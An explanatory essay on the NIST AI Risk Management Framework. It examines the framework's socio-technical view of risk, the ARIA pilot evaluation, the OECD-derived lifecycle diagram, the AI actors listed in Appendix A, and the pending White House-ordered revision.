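# The AI lifecycle and AI actors model in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

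## The framework and its view of AI risk as socio-technical

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. It was developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to the agency's web guide, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

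The framework is voluntary. NIST addresses it to organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. They can adopt as much of it as their resources allow and decide how much risk they are willing to bear. NIST sets one fairly firm limit, though nobody enforces it. If severe harm is happening, significant harm is close, or the risk is catastrophic, development and deployment should stop until the organisation has the risk under control.

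The practical part of the framework is the Core, which lists 72 outcomes under four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up the policies, training and lines of responsibility that the other three functions depend on. Under Map, it finds out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it might affect, then makes an initial decision on whether to build or deploy it. Under Measure, staff analyse and track the risks found during mapping, using numbers where they can. Under Manage, the organisation decides which risks to treat first, how to monitor the system in use and how to recover when it fails.

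NIST is revising version 1.0 on instructions from the White House to remove certain wording. NIST's pages showed no "AI RMF 2.0" in August 2026, and no draft had surfaced by early December, although several websites already announce that version. Since the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, NIST has used "super intelligence" (SI) for AI of every kind in new documents, such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

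### Risk and who bears it

NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining the two. The definition follows ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management, and is not specific to AI. Consequences can be good as well as bad, so the definition also covers opportunities, though most of the framework concerns harm.

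Harm can fall on people, organisations or ecosystems. People can lose rights, safety or economic opportunities, individually or as members of a group that a system discriminates against. An organisation can lose money, data or its reputation. NIST uses "ecosystems" to include the financial system and supply chains as well as natural resources and the environment.

Both quantities in the definition depend on facts outside the software, so the same model could pose different risks in two branches of one bank. For example, a bank might use a model to flag loan applications as risky. The model's error rate on a set of old applications depends only on the model and those applications. The number of people wrongly denied a loan also depends on whether the clerk treats a flag as advice or as a verdict, whether applicants can appeal, and whether this year's applicants resemble the old ones. How much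 a denial hurts them depends on whether another bank will lend to them.

### The argument from use

NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that they consist of technology that people build, operate and live with. In its view, their risks arise from the technology together with how people use it, who operates it, what other AI systems it interacts with and the society around it. Tests on the model alone therefore cannot reveal all of the risk, so people who know the setting have to help find it. NIST never sets out this argument in one place, but support for it appears in different parts of the document.

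Some of that support comes from the way companies now build AI. One firm trains and releases a general model, and another uses it for a particular task. The first firm often has no information about that task, and the second may not realise that its use carries risks the first did not consider. Risk can also be latent early in a system's life and grow as the system changes, so a measurement taken during development can differ from one taken a year into service even if both are accurate.

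NIST's treatment of bias makes the case in more detail. It distinguishes three kinds, any of which can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent:

- *Systemic bias* lies in datasets, but also in the norms and procedures of the organisations that build and use AI, and in society at large.
- *Computational and statistical bias* lies in data and algorithms, and often comes from samples that do not represent the population.
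- *Human-cognitive bias* lies in how people think about a system's purpose, read its output and fill in what is missing.

An engineer with access to the data and code could in principle find most computational and statistical bias. The same engineer would miss much of the systemic and human-cognitive bias, which comes from an office's procedures or from how a person interprets the system's output. NIST adds that a system's predictions can be fairly well balanced across demographic groups while the system remains unusable for people with disabilities.

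The three categories come from an earlier NIST document, Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. NIST announced it in March 2022 together with the first draft of the framework. The document, written by a team led by the NIST researcher Reva Schwartz, argued that efforts against bias had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and had overlooked people and institutions. NIST first applied this socio-technical view to bias, and the framework extends it to AI risk as a whole. The view fits some risks better than others. The theft of a model's files is largely a computer security problem wherever the model runs, and NIST acknowledges that a system for compressing video may need no human oversight.

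The framework develops this argument furthest in Appendix C, which covers how people and AI systems work together. Many AI systems depend on turning human behaviour into measurable quantities, and NIST warns that this can remove important context. For instance, a hiring model might record a two-year gap in someone's employment as the number 24. The data would no longer show whether the applicant spent those months caring for a parent or failing to find work, and no test on that data could recover the reason.

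NIST also claims in the appendix that in some tasks, such as judgements about what one sees, a person working with an AI system can make more biased decisions than either would alone. In other arrangements, according to NIST, the two make up for each other's weaknesses and do better together. If this is right, testing the model and the person separately would miss both effects. However, NIST cites no experiment for the claim in the appendix and lists the whole subject among issues that need more research.

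The argument from here to participation is weaker. If a laboratory test misses what happens on a hospital ward, somebody needs information from the ward, but usage logs, incident reports or a trial could supply much of it without giving nurses or patients any say. NIST's better reason for participation is that it helps a team learn what to look for. A team that has never seen the ward does not know which of its assumptions are wrong or which harms it should log, and some of the people at risk never use the system, so they do not appear in its logs. This is a good reason to ask the people affected, but it does not establish how much influence they should have. NIST does not specify an amount either. It says the functions should reflect diverse perspectives, "potentially including" those of people outside the organisation, and that the amount of outside engagement may vary with the risk and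 the organisation's own policies.

### ARIA: an attempt to measure risk in use

In the framework, NIST says only that measurements in a laboratory or other controlled environment "may differ" from the risks that emerge in operation. In 2024 it set up a research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), led by Schwartz, to study the difference. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) widened the study from the model alone to the model and its users together. Schwartz told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that ARIA was for research and not for oversight or certification.

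Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications were chatbots, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. In "TV Spoilers", the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for guarding private or dangerous information. "Meal Planner" required recipes that respected a user's diet, and represented the risks of personalised output, such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder" involved travel planning, where the risk was that the chatbot would confidently state falsehoods.

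Each task came with a guardrail, a rule on what the chatbot must withhold and what it must provide, so a chatbot could break it by refusing too much or by revealing too much. NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its guardrail. In field testing, people used the chatbot for their own purposes within the task, such as planning a trip they might take, and then filled in a questionnaire.

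Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues. The appendices that NIST (2025) published with the pilot report list 964 risk assessments. When asked whether the chatbot had violated its guardrail, annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, or about 15 per cent of the answers, even though they could see the full dialogue and had a rule that NIST had written for the purpose. The other 223 assessments stopped at an earlier question. A smaller set of calibrated judgements contained 49 yes and 218 no answers.

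NIST then combined the labels and questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published three examples.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each did a different task, so the relevant comparison is between the three scores in each row. The scripted test gave the lowest score for the travel and television chatbots, as one would expect from the socio-technical argument, but by far the highest for the meal planner.

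The levels drew on partly different questions, but the pattern holds if one averages only the five annotator questions that model testing and field testing share. Between the scripted model tests and the field tests, the travel chatbot's average rises from 0.7 to 2.1 and the television chatbot's from 2.3 to 2.9, while the meal planner's falls from 6.3 to 2.8. On the guardrail question alone, even the television chatbot did worse in the scripted tests (5.0) than in the field (3.3). Some of this must come from the scripts. The meal planner's script had eight prompts, including a request for burgers "the more raw, the better" and another on behalf of someone with coeliac disease, and most people planning dinner make less difficult requests.

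The pilot therefore supports NIST's 2023 statement that laboratory and field results may differ, but not the stronger claim that laboratory tests generally understate risk. Even the first conclusion rests on three examples without margins of error, and NIST says it still has to work out how to handle uncertainty. The scores also measure only whether the chatbot was valid and reliable, which is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other six include safety, privacy and fairness.

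A more basic limit of the design is that every session paired one tester with one chatbot. The experiment therefore left out people whom a system harms without their ever using it, like the applicant whose loan the clerk turns down. Organisations that follow the framework are supposed to keep such people in mind. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run ARIA-style evaluations.

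### The trouble with measuring it

If risk depends on everyone who handles a system and everywhere it is used, it is very hard to quantify. Defining risk as likelihood multiplied by magnitude is of little use when nobody can estimate either. NIST acknowledges much of this in the framework. It names the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" as a problem for the whole field, and adds that measures can be too simple, that people can game them, and that they can miss differences between affected groups. Where an AI system replaces human work, a fair comparison needs a measure of how well people did that work before, which is also hard to obtain systematically.

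NIST replies that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. This seems right, and it is an objection both to developers who report only what a benchmark can score and to critics who treat every unknown as a danger. But it leaves organisations to rely on judgement for much of what the framework asks of them, including what to measure and where to set the threshold.

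Agreement on how to evaluate AI systems and measure their risks has been slow. In July 2026 an international network of state institutes, whose members are the European Union and nine countries including the United States, completed its first guide to good practice in evaluation. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting by its British member, the AI Security Institute, reports that participants were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST notes that a developer may measure risk differently from the company that deploys its model, and that the developer may not disclose its method.

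## The lifecycle diagram and its OECD source

NIST adapted its lifecycle diagram from the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It wrote the framework for policy makers, regulators and legislators, who have to describe an AI system before deciding which rules suit it. A virtual assistant, a self-driving car and a program that recommends videos to children are all AI systems, but they carry very different risks.

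The OECD describes a system under five headings, which it calls dimensions:

- *People & Planet* covers the people who use the system or feel its effects, whether they can opt out, and what it does to human rights, well-being, work and the environment.
- *Economic Context* covers the sector, the business function, the scale of use and whether the activity is a critical one.
- *Data & Input* covers where the data and expert knowledge come from, how people or machines collect them, and their format.
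- *AI Model* covers the technical type of the model, how developers build it and what they use it for.
- *Task & Output* covers what the system does, such as forecasting or recognition, and how far it acts on its own.

*Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the OECD's slides for the framework's launch, applies these headings to a credit-scoring system. Bank employees with no AI expertise use the system, loan applicants cannot opt out of it, and its data are often personal. It forecasts behaviour, operates under some human supervision, and can keep changing while in use.

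The OECD also divides the life of a system into six phases: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and use, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The phases do not have to happen in that order. The OECD links them to the dimensions to identify who is accountable. For example, a regulator who finds a fault in a system's data can look to the data collection and processing phase to identify the people who did that work.

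More than 60 experts agreed on the OECD's classification scheme, and a 2021 consultation drew over 850 comments and survey responses. Testers gave more consistent answers when the application was more specific. When the OECD classified GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, it warned that nearly every answer depended on whether someone used the model for medical advice, content filtering or creative writing. The scheme had the same weakness when NIST applied it to AI of every kind.

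### Figures 2 and 3

NIST presents its version in two figures in *Audience* (2023), the chapter of the framework on who should use it. Figure 2 is a set of concentric circles. People & Planet is at the centre and represents human rights and the well-being of society and the planet. The four dimensions in which people build and run a system surround it: Application Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. The outer circle contains the lifecycle stages. NIST says risk management should ideally start with the Plan and Design stage and continue through all the others.

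NIST describes the people in the People & Planet dimension as a separate audience that "informs" the primary audience, the people who do or manage the work in the other four dimensions. The central position of People & Planet in the diagram does not give the people in it any control.

Figure 3 lays the circles out as columns and matches each stage to a dimension. It has seven stages because NIST adds a "Use or Impacted By" stage for the People & Planet dimension. The OECD's launch slides had already paired a stage with almost the same name with that dimension. The table below shortens the activities in Figure 3 and takes the TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) work from NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes it more fully.

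| Dimension | Stage | Activities | TEVV work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application Context | Plan and Design | Set out the system's concept, objectives, assumptions and requirements | Check the design assumptions against the intended setting |
| Data and Input | Collect and Process Data | Gather, check and clean data; document the dataset | Check the assumptions behind data collection and measurement |
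| AI Model | Build and Use Model | Create or select algorithms; train models | Validate and assess the model |
| AI Model | Verify and Validate | Verify, validate and calibrate the model; interpret its output | Validate and assess the model |
| Task and Output | Deploy and Use | Run a pilot; check legal compliance and fit with older systems; manage organisational change | Test and recalibrate the whole system in production |
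| Application Context | Operate and Monitor | Run the system and keep assessing its output and impacts | Test updates, track incidents, detect emergent properties, provide redress |
| People & Planet | Use or Impacted By | Use the system, assess its impacts, seek remedies, advocate for rights | None listed in Appendix A |

Application Context appears twice, at planning and at operation. NIST does not explain why, but the OECD's slides had already put Economic Context at both points. This is probably because planners have to make assumptions about the setting that only operators can check. A bank might plan a loan model assuming that clerks will read every flagged application, then discover in operation that they reject flagged applicants without reading anything. The same kinds of facts matter at both stages, so it makes sense to keep them under one heading.

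The text is less clear than the figures. In Appendix A, NIST calls the dimensions "phases", so a reader can easily mistake Task and Output, which is an aspect of the system, for a period of time.

### What NIST changed

One of the two changes NIST declares to the OECD scheme is the emphasis on TEVV throughout the lifecycle. In the OECD's list, verifying and validating is a separate phase between building a model and deploying it. NIST keeps that phase but adds checks to the phases before and after it. A team can therefore find a bad assumption before collecting data based on it, and can keep testing after launch. NIST says this allows both correction along the way and risk management after the fact. Figure 3 also separates the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, which NIST calls a best practice.

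The other declared change replaces Economic Context with the more general Application Context. The OECD's heading covers topics such as business models and sectors, which suit a bank better than a police force or a university laboratory. The new heading fits all three but is vaguer. The OECD lists properties to record under Economic Context, whereas NIST's figure gives only the name, so an organisation has to work out the contents under the Map function.

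NIST also changed the scheme's purpose, which it does not mention. The OECD wanted to help an outsider classify a system and treated the lifecycle as a complement to the dimensions. NIST uses the same parts to organise the work of the people who make and run the system. Dividing up that work requires knowing how many firms built the system, which a regulator does not need to know to classify it.

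### From groups to stages

NIST did not start from the OECD scheme. In the draft of March 2022, NIST sorted its audience into four groups:

- *AI system stakeholders*, who commission, fund, buy, develop or deploy a system and have most control over it
- *Operators and evaluators*, who run, monitor or test it
- *External stakeholders*, such as standards bodies and advocacy groups
- *The general public*, which is most likely to experience the effects directly

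In a note on the draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected to grouping operators with evaluators. McClean argued that the risk of facial recognition or surveillance technology can lie in its operation, so the operator is in a very different position from the auditor. The grouping also conflicted with the common "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who run a risky activity from those who oversee it and those who audit it.

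In the August 2022 draft, NIST dropped the four groups and adopted the OECD's dimensions and stages. This was an improvement, because the groups had sorted people by their relation to the system without showing when each had something to do. But it did not really answer McClean, because operators and auditors still appear together, now under Operate and Monitor, in both the August draft and version 1.0.

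### A separate track for the buyer

The Center for Inclusive Change sent NIST a proposed redrawing of the August figure, *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*. The Center accepted NIST's single line of stages for customised systems that a buyer commissions and works on with the developer as one team, such as a system that determines health insurance benefits. But a developer designs ready-made products, such as background-check software, without the buyer taking part in planning or training. The Center argued that NIST's figure may leave out several steps that buyers of these products need to take.

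The proposal therefore splits the later stages into two tracks. The buyer's track starts with procurement, when the buyer sees a demonstration, verifies compliance, reviews independent security audits and negotiates the contract. The buyer then pilots the product and trains staff. Once the system is in use, the buyer obtains consent from the people concerned, tells them that it uses the system, deletes ageing data and gives users a way to report adverse incidents. The developer's track starts with releasing the product to the market. The developer then helps the buyer configure it, watches for declining performance, publishes updates and notifies buyers of them. The developer also has to log and address grievances, whether they come from one person, a group or a fault across the whole system.

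Version 1.0 covers some of this, though NIST does not credit the Center and the overlap may be a coincidence. NIST lists procurement as a distinct kind of work in Appendix A and includes incident tracking and redress in the TEVV tasks for operation, but it did not adopt the two tracks. An employer that buys background-check software will find "verify regulatory compliance" under Deploy and Use in Figure 3, but cannot tell from the figure whether it, the seller or both must do this. Responsibility for incidents is also unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

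### One model, many deployers

The two tracks would help when there is one seller and one buyer. General-purpose models are harder to handle, because thousands of firms may adapt the same one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by experts from many countries, divides their development into finer stages than NIST does. Developers pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, code and images to give it general knowledge. They or others then fine-tune it for particular tasks, and someone combines it with parts such as a user interface or a content filter to make a product. In NIST's lifecycle, all these steps have to fit into two stages, "Build and Use Model" and "Deploy and Use."

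The lifecycle can be made to fit general-purpose models. The activities under Build and Use Model include selecting a model as well as creating one, so a hospital that adapts a bought model can go through every stage for its own system. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) maps methods of adapting trained models onto NIST's stages one by one. The lifecycle is harder for the model's supplier to follow. The supplier is supposed to document the context of use at Plan and Design, but a general-purpose model may have a thousand deployers, each using it in a different context, and most of those contexts are unknown when training starts.

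In its Playbook, a companion to the framework with suggested actions, NIST tells organisations to expect others to reuse and repurpose widely deployed AI tools. But the diagram doesn't link one organisation's ring to the next. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, provides such a link by making "post-release reuse" a stage of its own, alongside pre-training and post-training. This stage includes fine-tuning by outsiders and the feedback that the community sends back.

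The OECD changed its own wording in May 2024, when it revised its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. It now describes the building phase as building models or adapting existing ones to specific tasks. It also lists testing and evaluation together with verification and validation, the same four activities as in NIST's TEVV.

### Systems that change while in use

A circular diagram suits a system that its developer updates, because the team can repeat the stages. NIST includes periodic updates and recalibration in the TEVV work for operation, and under MANAGE 4.1 in the Core, an organisation's monitoring plans should include change management. But NIST does not specify how large a change must be to return a system to an earlier stage, or which stage that should be. This gap is manageable for a bank that retrains its own loan model every quarter, because the bank at least knows when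 it has changed the model.

A deployer may not know that its AI system has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes this problem for model risk management, a discipline that developed in banking and assumes that a model stays the same until someone records a change. If a supplier updates the underlying language model, the deployer's validation can go out of date without its own change process recording anything. A new instruction in an AI agent's prompt can also change the system's purpose while the model stays the same. NIST's ring has the same weakness if an organisation treats Verify and Validate as a stage it has completed.

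*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that TEVV "breaks down" for agents. It says that TEVV measures a fixed output against a known baseline, while an agent generates its own sequence of steps and calls outside software as it goes, so its possible paths are too varied to validate in advance. The paper is right about the variety of paths, but it describes TEVV too narrowly. NIST includes detecting emergent properties and tracking incidents in operation, and its ARIA pilot judged open-ended conversations that had no single correct output. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a milder and more convincing criticism. It calls the AI RMF a strong foundation that is less specific about systems that use tools, keep a memory and go on making decisions, and it proposes a framework for agents with real-time oversight and clear limits on autonomy.

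*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) proposes a concrete design for such oversight, borrowed from control engineering. Monitoring acts as the sensor, and automatic checks compare what it detects with the current specification. When the two diverge, the system responds in a way engineers have already tested, such as retraining, reverting to an earlier version or referring the matter to a person. Whether a person must approve a change depends on how serious its consequences are, so routine changes need no sign-off. NIST's figures are compatible with this design but include no trigger, comparison or prescribed response. An organisation could therefore complete every stage in the table without assigning anyone to notice if its agent started doing a different job.

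### Retirement

The lifecycle diagram has no stage for decommissioning a system. GOVERN 1.7 in the Core calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, and MANAGE 4.1 includes decommissioning in post-deployment monitoring plans. Appendix A, however, does not list it among the tasks of any group of AI actors.

Much of the preparation for retiring an AI system has to happen early. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which turns the framework into a questionnaire, treats MANAGE 4.1 as relevant only once a system is in use. That is reasonable for a subcategory about post-deployment monitoring, but a bank that waits until then to plan for retiring the system may find that its contract gives it no right to the records it needs to answer a rejected applicant's appeal.

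Other lifecycles include retirement. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (2025) divides the life of an industrial AI system into ideation, development, operation and retirement. In its 2024 wording, the OECD adds a phase for retiring or decommissioning a system and notes that this decision can come at any point during operation. NIST's diagram therefore lacks both adaptation and retirement, which its OECD source now includes. According to NIST, the White House's instructions for revising the framework concern references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could therefore carry them out without redrawing the diagram.

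## The actors listed in Appendix A

In Appendix A, NIST describes the people who do the work at each stage of the lifecycle. It sorts that work into ten task groups and adds five other kinds of actor, most of them outside the organisation that runs the system. The first four groups in the table follow the stages from planning to operation, and the other six cover work that can come up at any point.

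| Task group | The work | Who typically does it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Design | Set the concept, objectives and requirements; gather, clean and document data | Data scientists, product managers, funders, lawyers, domain experts, diversity experts, members of affected communities |
| AI Development | Create or select models; train, calibrate, test and interpret them | Machine learning experts, developers, privacy experts, experts in the social setting of the deployment |
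| AI Deployment | Pilot the system; check compliance and fit with older systems; manage organisational change | System integrators, software developers, operators, end users, evaluators |
| Operation and Monitoring | Run the system and regularly assess its output and impacts | Operators, users who interpret the output, designers, auditors, compliance experts, managers, researchers |
| TEVV | Examine the system or its components; find and fix problems | Anyone who does this checking; NIST names no professions |
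| Human Factors | Design around the people who use the system, involve them, and evaluate their experience | Human factors professionals |
| Domain Expert | Supply knowledge of the sector or setting; help interpret output | Practitioners and scholars in the field |
| AI Impact Assessment | Assess accountability, harmful bias, product safety, liability and security | Assessors with technical, legal or socio-cultural expertise |
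| Procurement | Acquire models, products or services from outside | People with financial, legal or policy authority over the purchase |
| Governance and Oversight | Take responsibility for the organisation as a whole | Managers, senior leaders, the board of directors |

The groups describe kinds of work rather than job titles, so one person can belong to several. A doctor who helps a hospital set the objectives of a diagnostic system does both AI Design and Domain Expert work. The same doctor starts doing Operation and Monitoring work when they first use the system's output to treat a patient. A start-up with four employees might cover all ten groups. NIST itself lists evaluators under AI Design, AI Deployment, Operation and Monitoring, and AI Impact Assessment.

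The groups are a poor guide to who is accountable, because NIST doesn't separate the people accountable for the work from those who contribute to it. According to NIST, AI Design actors are "responsible" for planning, design and data work, so that the system is lawful and fit for its purpose. But the group includes funders and members of affected communities. A tenant who advises a housing agency on a screening model, for example, can hardly be held accountable for whether the model is lawful, and NIST presumably does not mean that.

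Appendix A lists a wide range of professions, even for work that looks purely technical. For example, it includes experts in the social setting of the deployment under AI Development, because the choice of what a model should predict depends on facts about that setting. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, complained that the first draft concentrated on technologists. It asked for more attention to business owners, programme managers, and specialists in human-centred design and organisational change. Version 1.0 meets much of this request.

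Appendix A covers procurement in one sentence, which mentions only people with the authority to buy. They may not know what to ask. MITRE had suggested some questions, such as who will monitor and maintain the system after the purchase, and whether the buyer can get access to the vendor's code and developers. A buyer without technical training would need help from the TEVV and Domain Expert groups before signing, but readers have to infer this from the other entries.

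### The five additional actors

NIST lists these separately because they are defined by their relation to the system more than by a task:

- *Third-party entities* supply or evaluate data, models, systems or services for another organisation. They do some or all of the design and development. NIST warns that their technology may be opaque, and that they may accept different levels of risk from the organisation that deploys it.
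- *End users* use the system for a particular purpose. They range from AI experts to people using such technology for the first time.
- *Affected individuals and communities* feel the effects of a system, or of decisions based on its output, directly or indirectly. They may never interact with it.
- *Other AI actors* provide norms or guidance on managing risk. They include trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, and advocacy, environmental and civil society groups.
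- *The general public* is the group most likely to experience the effects of AI directly.

Several of these actors overlap with the task groups. A company that sells a loan model to a bank does AI Development work and is a third party to the bank. End users also appear under AI Deployment, because pilot testing requires people to use the system.

The distinction between affected communities and the general public is slight. The most useful test is probably whether an organisation can find the people concerned. For example, a bank can contact the applicants it has turned down, but not everyone whose trust in lenders falls after a scandal.

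The appendix does not list regulators, legislators or courts. The norm-setting bodies it includes can publish a standard or campaign against a product, but most of them cannot force a company to do anything.

### Who counts as an AI actor

NIST takes its definition of AI actors from the OECD: "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. Appendix A also lists affected individuals, under the heading "Additional AI Actors", though some of them, such as a rejected loan applicant who never sees the bank's model, have no active role in any ordinary sense. The entry for the general public is even odder, because NIST writes that the public may provide the motivation for actions taken by "the AI actors", which suggests that the public is not one of them.

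This matters because NIST attaches duties to the term. It makes all AI actors jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose, and says they all work together to manage risks. If the term includes the loan applicant, then the applicant shares responsibility for a decision the bank made without consulting them. Limiting the term to people who build, run or oversee systems avoids that result, but it fits badly with the Core, where NIST says organisations should tell "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" about incidents.

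Neither a narrow nor a wide reading of "AI actor" works throughout. The term is best read narrowly where NIST assigns responsibility and widely where it says whom to consult or inform. This was less of a problem in NIST's March 2022 draft, which used "stakeholders", a word that does not imply that a person does anything.

### Who may check the work

People who build a model are badly placed to notice their own mistakes. NIST deals with this in three places, and it separates different people in each:

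- The caption to Figure 3 separates those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, as a "best practice".
- In Appendix A, those who verify and validate are "ideally" distinct from those who test and evaluate.
- Under MEASURE 1.3 in the Core, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both.

The second separation is the least obvious. Following an international standard, NIST defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific use. Testing produces much of that evidence. Someone who designed a test may be slow to admit that it measured the wrong thing, so it helps if another person decides what the results show.

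Suppose a firm has two engineers, Ana and Ben. The firm follows the caption if Ana builds the model and Ben verifies and validates it. To follow Appendix A as well, the firm must have someone other than Ben test the model. Ana can do this, since NIST includes testing among the AI Development tasks. But then she runs all the tests on her own model, which few people would call independent testing. To follow both statements and have a tester who did not build the model, the firm needs a third person.

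Ben also meets MEASURE 1.3, as long as he stays out of development. If he finds a fault and rewrites part of the model to fix it, he has arguably become a front-line developer, and the firm needs someone else for the next assessment. A firm with two products could have each product's engineer assess the other product. A developer who works alone has to keep bringing in an outsider, because the assessments are meant to be regular.

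None of this gives the checker power over the result. Ben may report to Ana, and she may release the model against his advice. NIST says that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not say how independent assessors must be from the firm that chooses and pays them. The cost is also a difficulty for small firms. MITRE had asked for examples of the problems that small and medium-sized organisations would face, but Version 1.0 says only that their challenges may differ from those of large organisations, depending on their capabilities and resources.

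MITRE also proposed limiting the effort by letting a system's potential impact determine when it needs independent review. This seems the best answer for a team of two. The two of them could check a tool that sorts holiday photographs and pay an outside assessor to check one that sorts patients.

### What affected people can do

In Section 2 of the framework, NIST places affected people in the audience that informs the main one, along with end users, trade associations, standards bodies, researchers and campaigners. These actors can explain a system's setting and effects, supply norms and guidance, and promote discussion of trade-offs, such as those between civil liberties and the economy. They can also "designate boundaries for AI operation", whether technical, societal, legal or ethical.

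The power to set boundaries is weaker than it sounds. NIST describes no procedure for making a boundary binding on the organisation, and a trade association and a tenants' group could easily set different ones.

Appendix A gives affected people a stronger position, at least formally. As AI Design actors, community members would help to set a system's objectives and requirements while these are still easy to change. For example, they could question the purpose of a tenant-screening model as well as its error rate. However, AI Design is the only task group in which NIST names them. After the design stage, they depend mostly on being consulted and on the feedback and appeal channels that MEASURE 3.3 describes.

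An organisation that follows the framework chooses which community members to invite. The framework does not entitle community members to see an assessment, stop a deployment or have a decision reversed, and any appeal goes to a process that the organisation set up. Any stronger right would have to come from a law or a contract.

The weakest point is in MEASURE 1.3, where organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". NIST defines risk tolerance as the readiness to bear risk in order to achieve one's objectives. In lending, the bank loses money if a borrower defaults, but much of the risk falls on applicants, who suffer if the model wrongly rejects a good application. The wording therefore gives a bank that tolerates such errors less reason to consult the people they harm, when it should give the bank more.

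In its comments on the March 2022 draft, MITRE wanted NIST to spell out the role of the general public as affected stakeholders and to put more about "actionable redress" into the Manage and Govern functions. It also wanted NIST to describe risk more specifically, stating what the risk is and who bears it. MITRE thought users, ethicists and others should take part from the beginning, when an organisation decides whether AI is the right technology.

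ITI (2022), a trade association for large technology companies, pointed out that many AI systems are not human-facing, such as those that analyse weather data, factory defects or road conditions. It argued that applying the same requirements to these systems as to a hiring system would be "onerous" and would hold back innovation.

ITI makes a reasonable point about weather sensors, and version 1.0 partly reflects it. NIST allows a lower initial priority for systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, but warns that they can still have downstream safety or social effects. ITI's own example of road analysis shows why the warning is necessary. If a city uses the analysis to decide which streets to repair first, residents of the other streets are affected without interacting with the system. ITI also suggested asking whether a system can affect a person's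 safety or fundamental rights. That is a better test than whether it interacts with people, because it would cover those residents.

ITI also objected to a passage on fairness in the draft that said "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". The association thought this implied a duty to do more than reduce harmful bias, without specifying what else was required. The fairness section of version 1.0 omits the sentence, but NIST still says there that a system can be unfair after its developers have dealt with harmful bias, so ITI's complaint about vagueness still applies. With the deletion, affected communities also lost an acknowledgement that some of them might want a system withdrawn rather than improved.

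### The wording the White House wants removed

The current revision may remove some of the text on participation. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* web page, the instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, a list of policy recommendations for federal agencies.

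Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, reported that a review found no explicit mention in the framework of two of the three subjects, "misinformation" and "climate change". The nearest environmental wording includes MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, and the environmental groups in Appendix A. NIST could keep both and still comply with the literal instruction.

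DEI is different. The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" appears in the title of GOVERN 3, which gives priority to such processes in an organisation's workforce, and in the list of experts who do AI Design work. Related wording is more scattered:

- GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, and counts disciplines, experience and expertise as diversity alongside demographics.
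- MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.
- In Section 2, NIST says that teams should ideally be diverse in both demographics and disciplines.
- In Appendix A, human factors professionals help to inform "interdisciplinary and demographic diversity".

An editor could cut the demographic terms from these passages and keep the call for a mix of disciplines. GOVERN 3 would need more work because its other subcategory, GOVERN 3.2, covers human oversight and the division of roles between people and AI systems, not who is on the staff. NIST would have to give GOVERN 3.2 a new heading or move it.

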